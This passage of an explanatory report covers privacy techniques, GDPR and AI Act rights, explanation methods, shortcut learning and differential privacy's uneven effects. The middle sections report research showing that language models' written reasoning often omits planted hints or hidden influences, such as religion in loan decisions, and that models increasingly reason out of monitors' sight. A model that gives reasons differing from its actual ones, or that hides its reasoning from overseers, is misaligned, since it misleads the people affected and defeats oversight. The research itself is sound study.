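
Vendors describe several other techniques as privacy-preserving. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own computers and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, but keeps the records. Encrypted computation lets a company process data that it can't read. De-identification removes names, addresses and other identifying details.

| Technique | What it protects | Against whom | What it leaves exposed |
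|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | The raw records | The coordinator and the other hospitals | Whatever the model changes and the finished model reveal |
| Encrypted computation | Data during processing | The company that runs the computers | The decrypted result, and everything if someone steals the key |
| De-identification | The link between a record and a name | Readers with no other information about the person | People whom someone can identify by combining data sets |
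| Differential privacy | One person's contribution to a result | Anyone who sees the result, whatever else they know | The raw data, and conclusions that don't depend on that person's data |

De-identification is the most common of the four and has a poor record. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a de-identified medical database by matching its records to the public voter list on sex, postcode and date of birth. Near and Darais cite Sweeney's estimate that those three facts single out 87 per cent of Americans. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it treats all information as potentially identifying.

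Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about someone. If a study shows that smokers have a higher risk of cancer, an insurer can apply the finding to a smoker who never took part. The study would have reached the same result without that smoker, so the definition doesn't count this as a loss of privacy, even though the smoker might consider it one.

The techniques protect against different people, so developers often combine them. Hospitals that train a model together can keep their records on site and also add noise to the model updates they send. This is worth doing because, as *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* notes, access to a model's parameters can sometimes let an attacker reconstruct training records in full.

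None of these techniques gives patients control or makes an improper purpose acceptable. The software that predicts which nurses will strike could use encryption and a very small ε. No nurse's record would leak, but their employer would still punish them using information they gave as employees.

### What European law asks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations use personal data for, as well as whether they keep them secret. Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for a specific, legitimate purpose and not reuse them in ways incompatible with it. Under data minimisation, the data must be adequate, relevant and necessary for that purpose. If a version of the deterioration score with 60 inputs worked as well as the one with 97, the vendor would struggle to justify the other 37. The law also prohibits processing health data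 unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so vendors have a strong incentive to call their models anonymous. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the GDPR. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that it doesn't, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

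This standard is demanding because it covers "every person". An attack that barely beats chance on average might still succeed against the one patient with a rare diagnosis. The EDPB counts differential privacy in a developer's favour, but it sets no value for ε and treats no single measure as decisive. It also accepts that an internal model may need less testing than one that anyone can download. Successful tests are evidence of resistance only to the attacks they cover. If the authority can't confirm from the developer's documentation that the measures work, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability.

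If the score isn't anonymous, the hospital should make an appropriate assessment of whether the vendor developed it lawfully. If it is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model, even if the vendor trained it unlawfully. The GDPR still applies to the records of current patients that the hospital feeds into the model.

The EU's Court of Justice has since made the definition of personal data depend more on who holds the data. In a September 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, it held that data whose names have been replaced by codes aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. Two months later, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR and letting developers rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI. On the court's reasoning, coded records that the hospital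 sends to its vendor might not be personal data for the vendor. They remain personal data for the hospital, which knows whose they are and must tell patients who receives them.

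## Explainability: what is explained, to whom, and whether it is true

The GDPR also entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions about them, but it isn't obvious what such an explanation has to contain. A doctor who asks why the hospital's software raised an alert could get several correct answers.

NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability by the question each one answers. Suppose a hospital's software raises an alert about a patient. Transparency covers what happened: the patient's score was 95, the threshold was 94, and the hospital was running a particular version of the software. Explainability covers how the model combined 97 facts about the patient into one number. Interpretability covers why the score is high and what it means for the doctor. The doctor might learn that the patient's breathing rate has climbed since midnight, and that patients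 with scores this high are more likely than others to die or need intensive care.

*The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) found that Amazon's definitions of explainability and interpretability are nearly the reverse of NIST's, and that some researchers treat the words as synonyms. In ISO/IEC 22989, a separate AI vocabulary, explainability answers the question "why?". The EU's expert group made explainability one part of transparency, alongside traceability and communication. A vendor that advertises "explainable AI" could therefore mean a log, a description of the model or a reason for each alert, so the hospital has to ask which.

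The right answer also depends on who is asking. NIST wants descriptions to suit the listener's role, knowledge and skill, which vary considerably among the people involved with the hospital's score.

| Who asks | What they want to find out | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor on the ward | Whether to act on this alert | The measurements that raised this patient's score most |
| Patient or family | Whether the hospital treated the patient properly | The part the score played in the patient's care, in plain words |
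| Hospital manager | Where to use the score and at what threshold | The kinds of patient the score tends to miss |
| Vendor's engineer | Why the model fails on some patients | A detailed account of the model's calculations |

### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation. A nurse working out the National Early Warning Score adds three points if the patient takes 25 or more breaths a minute, adds points for the other measurements in the same way, and can see exactly where the total came from. Computer scientists call such models "interpretable", but NIST uses that word for something else, so "readable" is clearer. Whether a model is readable depends more on its size than its type. A decision tree with five questions is easy to follow, for example, but a model that adds together the answers of a thousand trees is too large for anyone to follow.

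For an opaque model, developers use a second program to explain the outputs afterwards. One common method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its partners. The method treats the model's inputs as the partners and its score as the proceeds.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications using only income and debt, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant earns more than the typical applicant but also owes more, scores 54, and is refused. To find out what each input contributed, an explanation program runs the model four times: with the applicant's real income and debt, with only the real income, with only the real debt, and with neither. It uses typical values in place of any real ones it leaves out.

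| Taken from this applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor debt | 50 |
| Income alone | 60 |
| Debt alone | 40 |
| Income and debt | 54 |

Income's contribution depends on when the program adds it. If income comes first, it raises the score from 50 to 60, a gain of 10. If debt comes first, income raises the score from 40 to 54, a gain of 14. Income's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, +12. Debt lowers the score by 10 if it comes first and by 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −8. The two values account for the whole difference between the baseline and the applicant's score, since 50 + 12 − 8 = 54.

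The program has to average because the inputs interact. Taken separately, income adds 10 points and debt removes 10, which would leave the score at 50, but the applicant scored 54. The method splits the extra 4 points equally between income and debt. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model requires it.

With more inputs, the program averages over every order in which it could add them. The hospital's 97 inputs have about 1.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> possible combinations, so programs rely on shortcuts or estimates. They may also run the model on patients who couldn't exist, combining one person's blood pressure with a typical person's heart rate. The result also depends on the baseline. An income that counts in an applicant's favor relative to typical applicants might count against them relative to people who got loans. A value of +12 for income doesn't mean that a pay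 rise would add 12 points.

The applicant may find a counterfactual explanation more useful. It describes a change that would have led to a different result: "If you had owed €8,000 instead of €15,000, you would have scored 60 and we would have approved the loan." If €8,000 is the typical debt, the table already shows this score as the one for income alone. But a higher income might also have been enough, and the bank chooses which change to mention.

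Doctors need to interpret counterfactuals carefully. A doctor may learn that the alert would not have gone off if the patient had been taking 18 breaths a minute instead of 26. The doctor then knows to look at the patient's breathing, but slowing it with a sedative would lower the score without making the patient any safer.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who receives it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". If a bank told every refused applicant that they had too much debt, the explanation would often be plausible, whatever its model had based the decision on. A faithful explanation can also sound implausible. For example, the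 hospital's score might rise because a nurse took an extra set of measurements at three in the morning, if nurses tend to do that when a patient worries them.

The bank can check its counterfactual by running the model again with a debt of €8,000. Explanations written by language models are much harder to check. These models often produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps leading up to the answer, which reads like an explanation. The January 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* expected such reasoning to be "adequately faithful", although it also cited studies in which models justified wrong answers convincingly. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) described substantial evidence that written reasoning often doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer.

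*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness into four conditions. Most of its examples are simple arithmetic problems, such as finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13.

| Condition | What it requires | How written reasoning can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step affects the answer | A model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" |
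| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the steps | A model copies a wrong total from the question and presents it as its own sum |
| Completeness | The steps include every important cause | A model adds 36 and 59 partly by a learned shortcut, but describes carrying the one |
| Soundness | The steps follow the rules of good reasoning | A model works out the long side as 16, then uses the correct 13 without comment |

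Soundness fits badly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues call all four necessary, but also accept that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly. They are right that it isn't strictly required. If a model reached a diagnosis through a bad inference, a faithful explanation would include that inference.

### Testing what language models write

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a suggested answer in the text, and look at the cases where the model switches to the suggestion. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that changed the answer. In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent.

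Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on a model's training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a doctor who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

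Planted hints are artificial, but models' explanations also leave out influences that occur in ordinary documents. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models paired versions of 2,500 invented loan applications. In one experiment, the versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but where the two versions received different decisions, it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of its responses. For one pair, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one response and wrote in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

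Some of those differences were probably due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. In those cases, religion did not affect the answer, so the model had no such influence to report. The 3.7-point gap is harder to explain by chance, which should favour neither group. An applicant who received the refusal would have seen only an ordinary financial reason and had no cause to suspect another.

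Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. A language model's calculations run along many paths at once, and any short text has to omit some of them, so the explanation may be incomplete but not unfaithful. The hint test classed at least 80 per cent of explanations from three small models as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava gave those explanations two other tests. One replaced the written reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. The other made the model unlearn individual steps. For one model, at least half of the explanations this second test could assess contained a step that mattered to the answer.

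They also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it reached nearly 90 per cent for one model but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. When the hint was metadata or marks beside the answers, extra attempts made little difference.

This is a good reason not to rely on the hint test alone, but it doesn't much help the loan applicant, who gets one letter, not sixteen. If that letter omits the sentence that tipped the decision, it hardly matters to the applicant whether the letter is called "unfaithful" or "incomplete". The dispute is partly about terminology, since Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness.

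Written reasoning is more dependable when a model can't do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that support this, and another in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Written reasoning is also more faithful in models trained to reason at length, though far from perfect, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

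But models depend less and less on writing out their reasoning. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. One sign is that models can solve harder problems without showing their working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for the models the institute had tested before.

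Language models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text, which is what developers train them to do first. If the hospital's language model can reach a conclusion about a patient without writing anything down, the reasons it gives in the discharge letter may have played no part in that conclusion.

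The institute's main concern is monitoring, which requires less than explanation does. A monitor can catch a model that plans to cheat if the model writes down any part of the plan, so even unfaithful reasoning can be useful. An explanation for a patient, however, must give the model's actual reasons. Even so, many researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 21.7 per cent used methods or safety arguments that depend on the reasoning being faithful. Among the 35 medical papers, which they also checked by hand, the share was 40 per cent (14 papers).

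### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

One solution is to use only models that people can read. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate, which NIST also describes as a possibility. The patterns in medical or financial data are complicated, and a model simple enough to read may have to leave some of them out.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it, and any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also thinks the belief that readable models are less accurate is largely a myth for tabular data, in which every column means something, such as age, debt or heart rate. Many different models usually reach nearly the same accuracy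 on such data, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is readable. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build an opaque model of loan repayment and explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

The argument against later explanations is too sweeping, because a counterfactual can be exactly true of an opaque model, even if it reveals only a small part of it. The argument about accuracy is stronger, though it is only a claim about what usually happens. The hospital studies don't settle it. In the Yale New Haven comparison, the readable National Early Warning Score performed better than one AI product and worse than eCARTv5. But a nurse can add up that score by hand, and a computer could build a better readable model from the same 97 inputs. A vendor who says that a model must be opaque to be accurate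 should be able to name the readable model that its product outperformed.

Rudin's argument about tabular data doesn't apply to language models. A single word or pixel means little by itself, so the model has to build its own concepts, which people find hard to interpret. Developers can make a language model's calculations easier to trace by training it with most of its internal connections set to zero, but Barez and colleagues note that such models perform worse and would have to be impractically large to match ordinary ones. So the hospital may be able to get a readable deterioration score without losing much accuracy, but no readable model can yet write discharge letters as well as an opaque one.

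### What people can legally demand

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on how much an organisation must explain. Case C-203/22 began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check had found that the customer wasn't creditworthy. For automated decisions like this, the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The customer and the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, disagreed about what that meant.

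On 27 February 2025 the court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It also set out how authorities should deal with trade secrets.

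On a natural reading, the word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful as well as clear. If a bank's language model refuses a loan because of a sentence about religion but writes that the applicant's debts are too high, the bank hasn't explained the procedure it applied, and it may not know that it hasn't.

The AI Act adds a separate right in Article 86, which covers decisions that people make with the help of AI.

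| | GDPR, as the court read it in C-203/22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls how the system uses the data | The deployer |
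| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR right but seems to require less detail about the model. A bank might comply by saying that a low credit score was a major factor and that an employee confirmed the refusal, without explaining how the model produced the score. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

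Neither right fits the patient who collapsed without an alert. Article 86 covers systems on a list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring and emergency triage but not medical devices in general, so a ward deterioration score probably falls outside it. The GDPR right is for fully automated decisions, but a nurse decided to move on to the next patient. The GDPR right may still apply, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The patient would have to argue that the ward relied on the score so heavily that the lack of an alert was, in effect, the decision.

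## Where the requirements overlap and support one another

The family of the patient who collapsed without an alert may have no legal right to an explanation of the score, but if a log recorded the score of 90, the threshold of 94 and the manager who set it, they could still find out what happened and whom to ask. The hospital could use the same log to count how often the score misses a deterioration.

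Requirements can overlap in three ways. Two requirements may call for the same practice, so a vendor who does the work once meets part of both. One piece of evidence may bear on two requirements, though an assessor who counts it under each may overrate the system. Finally, a change that improves a system in one respect may also improve it in another, but this overlap is causal and may not hold for every system.

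| Pair | Kind of overlap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and responsibility | Same evidence | A signed test report shows how often the score misses a deterioration and who vouches for that figure |
| Validity and privacy | Mutual improvement | Limiting the influence of each patient's record also limits how far a model can overfit |
| Validity and explainability | Same evidence | A map of what an image model relies on reveals that it is reading a label instead of the lungs |
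| Responsibility and privacy | Same practice | The vendor records who opened patients' files and why |
| Responsibility and explainability | Same practice | The vendor documents the model's logic and the reasons for its design |
| Privacy and explainability | Mutual improvement | A score with 60 inputs instead of 97 needs less data about each patient and is easier to describe |

Privacy and explainability have the least in common. Even the example in the table works only if the smaller model predicts about as well as the larger one.

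### One file for several duties

The AI Act contains many practices that serve more than one requirement. The table compares the European Commission's published wording of Articles 10 to 13, which cover high-risk systems.

| Article | What it requires | Main requirements served |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Data that are "sufficiently representative"; attention to their origin and, for personal data, "the original purpose of the data collection" | Validity, privacy |
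| 11, documentation | A file that demonstrates compliance with all the requirements for high-risk systems | All four, as far as the Act covers them |
| 12, logs | Automatic recording of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system | Responsibility, validity |
| 13, instructions | The expected level of accuracy and, where applicable, information "relevant to explain its output" | Validity, explainability |

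Under Article 10, a vendor that traces its patient records to their source can tell the hospital whether those patients resemble the hospital's own, and can check whether the records came from treatment, research or something else. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher et al., 2024) goes further and treats data governance as underpinning all six requirements it reviews. But the vendor can pass one check and fail the other, because records that represent the hospital's patients perfectly might still be unlawful to reuse.

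Article 10 also comes close to requiring construct validity, because providers must attend to their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under such a rule, the developers of the first Epic model would have had to consider whether billing codes were a good stand-in for sepsis, though they might still have decided that the codes were.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what goes into the technical file required by Article 11. Test reports must be "dated and signed by the responsible persons", which ties evidence of validity to named people. The file must also describe the system's general logic, where its data came from, and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the requirements. For a regulated product such as a medical device, the provider combines all this in one file with the paperwork that product law requires.

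*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers templates for this work. It has separate documents for data, models and applications, which refer to one another so that nobody has to enter the same facts twice. For example, the data team records where the data came from, and the model team links to that record. The templates also have fields for data protection assessments. Lucaj and colleagues tried them on a set of skin-tone images, a model that finds human outlines in photographs and a safety system for building sites. These trials show that people can fill in the templates, but not that a regulator would accept the result. The logging duty for AI in regulated products starts only on 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

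A shared record may also lack the detail that one of its purposes requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. Such a log from the night of the missed alert would show a score of 90 and no alert, but not whether anyone had told the nurse to assess breathless patients regardless of the score.

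Responsibility and privacy overlap in the duty to keep records. A provider that needs sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to correct bias in a high-risk system must record why other data would not be enough. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* also requires strict controls on access to the data and documentation of that access. These records protect patients partly by making the people who handle their data answerable for it.

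### How an explanation exposed a shortcut

In 2020 several research teams reported that their models could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar models to find out what such models learn. Like the earlier teams, they took their positive and negative images from different sources. The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one US hospital, and the 408 with it came from scientific publications and websites. A model could therefore predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the labels on the images.

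The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. This drop revealed a problem but not its cause, so DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality marker, a label that shows which side of the body is which.

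DeGrave and colleagues then tested what the maps suggested by swapping the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. A marker typical of positive images raised the model's estimate that the patient had COVID-19, and a marker typical of negative images lowered it. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. The explanation had therefore helped to show that the models weren't valid for diagnosing patients in other hospitals.

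A reassuring saliency map doesn't prove validity. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which the maps stayed nearly the same after researchers had randomised the model's internal numbers, so those maps can't have shown how the model reached its output. A map also can't highlight a shortcut that is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, found that with photographs of the eye, a model may rely on the wrong feature in the right part of the image.

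Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not be enough to tell whether a model relies on a shortcut. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a saliency map highlights a marker in the same way as it highlights a diseased lung. Someone has to know what radiologists look for and where the images came from to recognise the marker as a shortcut.

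Oh and Jin's harder example is the patient's position, which differed consistently between people with and without COVID-19 in both the training images and the Spanish ones. A model that relied on position could therefore pass a test in a new hospital. To expose it, researchers would need an image, real or edited, of a sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones, because more images of the usual kind wouldn't help.

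DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their results support using explanations alongside tests in other hospitals, since those tests can miss a shortcut. But researchers can also find shortcuts without explaining any individual output. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two US hospital systems, where 34.2 and 1.2 per cent of the images showed pneumonia. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the images from the two systems by hospital system alone would have scored 0.861.

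Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the diagnosis correlated with the hospital, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia in the training images at 5 per cent.

| Pneumonia rate in the two hospital systems | Score in the same two systems | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the models did better on images from the hospitals they were trained on and worse on images from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the models were using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

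### Why differential privacy can limit overfitting

A model trained on patient records overfits when it learns details that don't apply to other patients. Memorising these details is bad for the privacy of the patients in the records and for predictions about new patients, so a method that prevents it can help with both.

Differential privacy, the mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, does this in a way that can be calculated. Suppose a vendor trains the deterioration score twice, once with a certain patient's record and once without it. To the second model, this is a new patient. Differential privacy keeps the two models' probabilities of getting the patient wrong close together. Averaged over patients from the same population, this gives

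error rate on new patients ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × error rate on training patients + δ.

If the model makes errors on 10 per cent of its training patients and δ is negligible, an ε of 0.1 guarantees an average error rate of at most about 11 per cent on new patients. The limit rises to 27 per cent at an ε of 1 and to 74 per cent at an ε of 2, which is too weak to be of much use. The true gap between the error rates on training patients and new patients may be much smaller than these limits allow.

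Dwork and colleagues extended this idea to analysts who reuse the same data, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Test data are supposed to be new to the model, but if an analyst uses the test results to decide what to try next, information about the test patients gradually gets into the model.

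A hypothetical analyst has 1,000 test patients, half of whom deteriorated, and 1,000 prediction rules that are no better than tossing a coin. By luck, some rules are correct for slightly more than half of these patients. The analyst keeps those rules, reverses the predictions of the rest, and takes the majority prediction of all 1,000 for each patient. The majority prediction will be correct for roughly 79 per cent of the test patients, but only 50 per cent of new ones.

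Dwork and colleagues propose putting a program between the analyst and the test data. If a rule does about as well on the test data as on the training data, the program repeats the training result. Otherwise, it reports the test result with random noise added. The noise makes it harder to exploit the peculiarities of particular patients. In the coin-tossing example, even simple noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points would cut the vote's misleading score from 79 to about 60 per cent.

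The noise that protects privacy would also make it hard to tell a useless rule from one that is right 52 per cent of the time. Whether the protection is worth this loss of accuracy depends largely on the amount of data. With the usual method of adding noise to a count, an ε of 0.1 makes the count wrong by ten on average. That hardly matters among 10,000 patients, but among 50 patients with a rare disease it could hide the finding. A model can also perform almost equally on old and new data because it is poor on both. VaultGemma's developers, for example, accepted weaker performance in exchange for privacy.

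Differential privacy wouldn't have prevented the X-ray models' failure either. The shortcut they learned was a pattern across hundreds of images, so removing any one patient would have changed little. Differential privacy's guarantee for new patients applies when they come from the same population as the training data, but these models failed on patients from elsewhere.

### Does accountability presuppose transparency?

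NIST states that "accountability presupposes transparency". Strict liability is a good test of this claim because it makes someone pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. In many countries, for example, the keeper of a tiger must compensate anyone it injures, and the court doesn't have to find out why the tiger attacked.

A law could treat the hospital's software the same way and make the vendor pay for any harm it causes, without anyone having to explain how the model turned 97 facts into a score of 90. So NIST's claim is false if it means that people can face consequences for a system only when someone understands how it works.

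The family would still have to show that the patient suffered harm, that the software contributed to it and that this vendor supplied the software. Showing that the software contributed could be difficult, because the patient might have collapsed even if an alert had gone off. A log of scores and alerts would help, and it counts as transparency in NIST's sense, which covers information about a system and its outputs. NIST's claim is therefore plausible for transparency but not for explainability.

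The EU's 2024 directive on defective products is less strict than the rule for tigers, because the family would have to prove a defect. That may require technical information that only the vendor has, so the directive lets courts order the vendor to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect once the family shows that one is likely. The model's opacity then works partly against the vendor.

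Accountability includes explaining and justifying what was done, as well as paying compensation. A family that receives a payment may still not know why the hospital set the threshold at 94. The manager who chose that threshold could tell them how many missed patients and false alarms the hospital had expected from it, even if the manager could not explain the model's calculations.

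## When privacy conflicts with accuracy and fairness

The family might also ask whether the score misses patients like their relative more often than others. To find out, the hospital has to count the missed deteriorations in each group of patients, and these counts can expose people in small groups. If only three patients belong to a particular ethnic minority and the hospital reports that the score missed all three, anyone who knows them learns that each one deteriorated. Differential privacy prevents this by adding noise to the counts, but the noise distorts the figures for small groups the most.

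### The same noise for every group

Suppose that over several years, 10,000 patients from the ethnic majority deteriorated and the score missed 1,700 of them. Among patients from a small ethnic minority, 100 deteriorated and the score missed 25. The hospital treats the group sizes as public and publishes the number of missed patients in each group with differential privacy, at a strict ε of 0.1.

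The standard tool for counts is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number that is usually close to zero but occasionally large. The number's typical size is b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the count. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, b is 10, and the standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b, or about 14. The size of the group doesn't affect the noise, because the noise has to hide one person in either case.

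| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorated | 10,000 | 100 |
| Patients the score missed | 1,700 | 25 |
| True miss rate | 17% | 25% |
| Noise in the count (standard deviation) | 14 patients | 14 patients |
| Noise in the miss rate (standard deviation) | 0.14 percentage points | 14 percentage points |

The published rate for the majority would be almost exact. The rate for the minority could easily be 11 or 39 per cent, and about 4 per cent of the time the published count would be below zero. Nobody could tell from these figures that the score serves the minority worse.

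Miss rates for small groups are imprecise even without privacy noise. With 100 patients, chance alone gives the miss rate a standard error of about 4 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors calculate the smallest disparity they could detect in a group of a given size. Privacy noise raises that minimum, but its effect shrinks faster than chance error as groups grow. With ten times as many patients, the privacy noise in the rate falls to a tenth of its size, while the chance error falls only to about a third. In this example, chance error becomes the larger of the two once a group has somewhat more than 1,000 patients.

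### How private training treats unusual patients

Training a model takes thousands of small steps, and a private method has to protect each patient through all of them. In an ordinary step, a program takes a batch of patients and works out a gradient for each one, which is a list of adjustments that would improve the model's prediction for that patient. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the model. The usual private method for neural networks, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), adds two operations:

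1. **Clipping.** The program shrinks every gradient longer than a set bound, C, down to that length.
2. **Noise.** It adds random noise, in proportion to C, to the sum of the gradients before it adjusts the model.

Once a model has learned the common cases, the patients it still gets wrong have much longer gradients than typical patients. If the clipping threshold C is 1, a typical patient with a gradient of length 0.8 keeps all of their influence, while an unusual patient with a gradient of length 20 keeps a twentieth. Typical patients are also numerous, so their adjustments add up to much more than the noise, which can hide the adjustments for a handful of unusual patients.

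Clipping can distort a result even without noise. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of estimating an average of 0.4, where 60 per cent of the numbers are around 0 and 40 per cent are around 1. If the clipping limit C is tiny, a number far from the current estimate moves it no more than a number close by. The estimate then follows the majority and ends up near 0. Some training programs lower C automatically as the model improves, which can produce this error.

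*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) was the first paper to demonstrate the effect in trained models. The researchers trained one model to classify faces by gender, using 29,500 images of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. They trained another to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In both cases, private training reduced accuracy more for the smaller group. The tweet experiment is weaker evidence because the task was too hard for private training, so the researchers made it easier by adding a telltale emoji to most of the tweets.

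In an experiment with handwritten digits, researchers cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary model recognised 97 per cent of eights and 99 per cent of twos. With private training at an ε of 6.23, the model recognised 98 per cent of twos but only 77 per cent of eights. Private training clips gradients and adds noise. Either step alone reduced accuracy on eights to 93 per cent, so most of the loss came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, and after clipping, their gradients were too weak to stand out from the noise.

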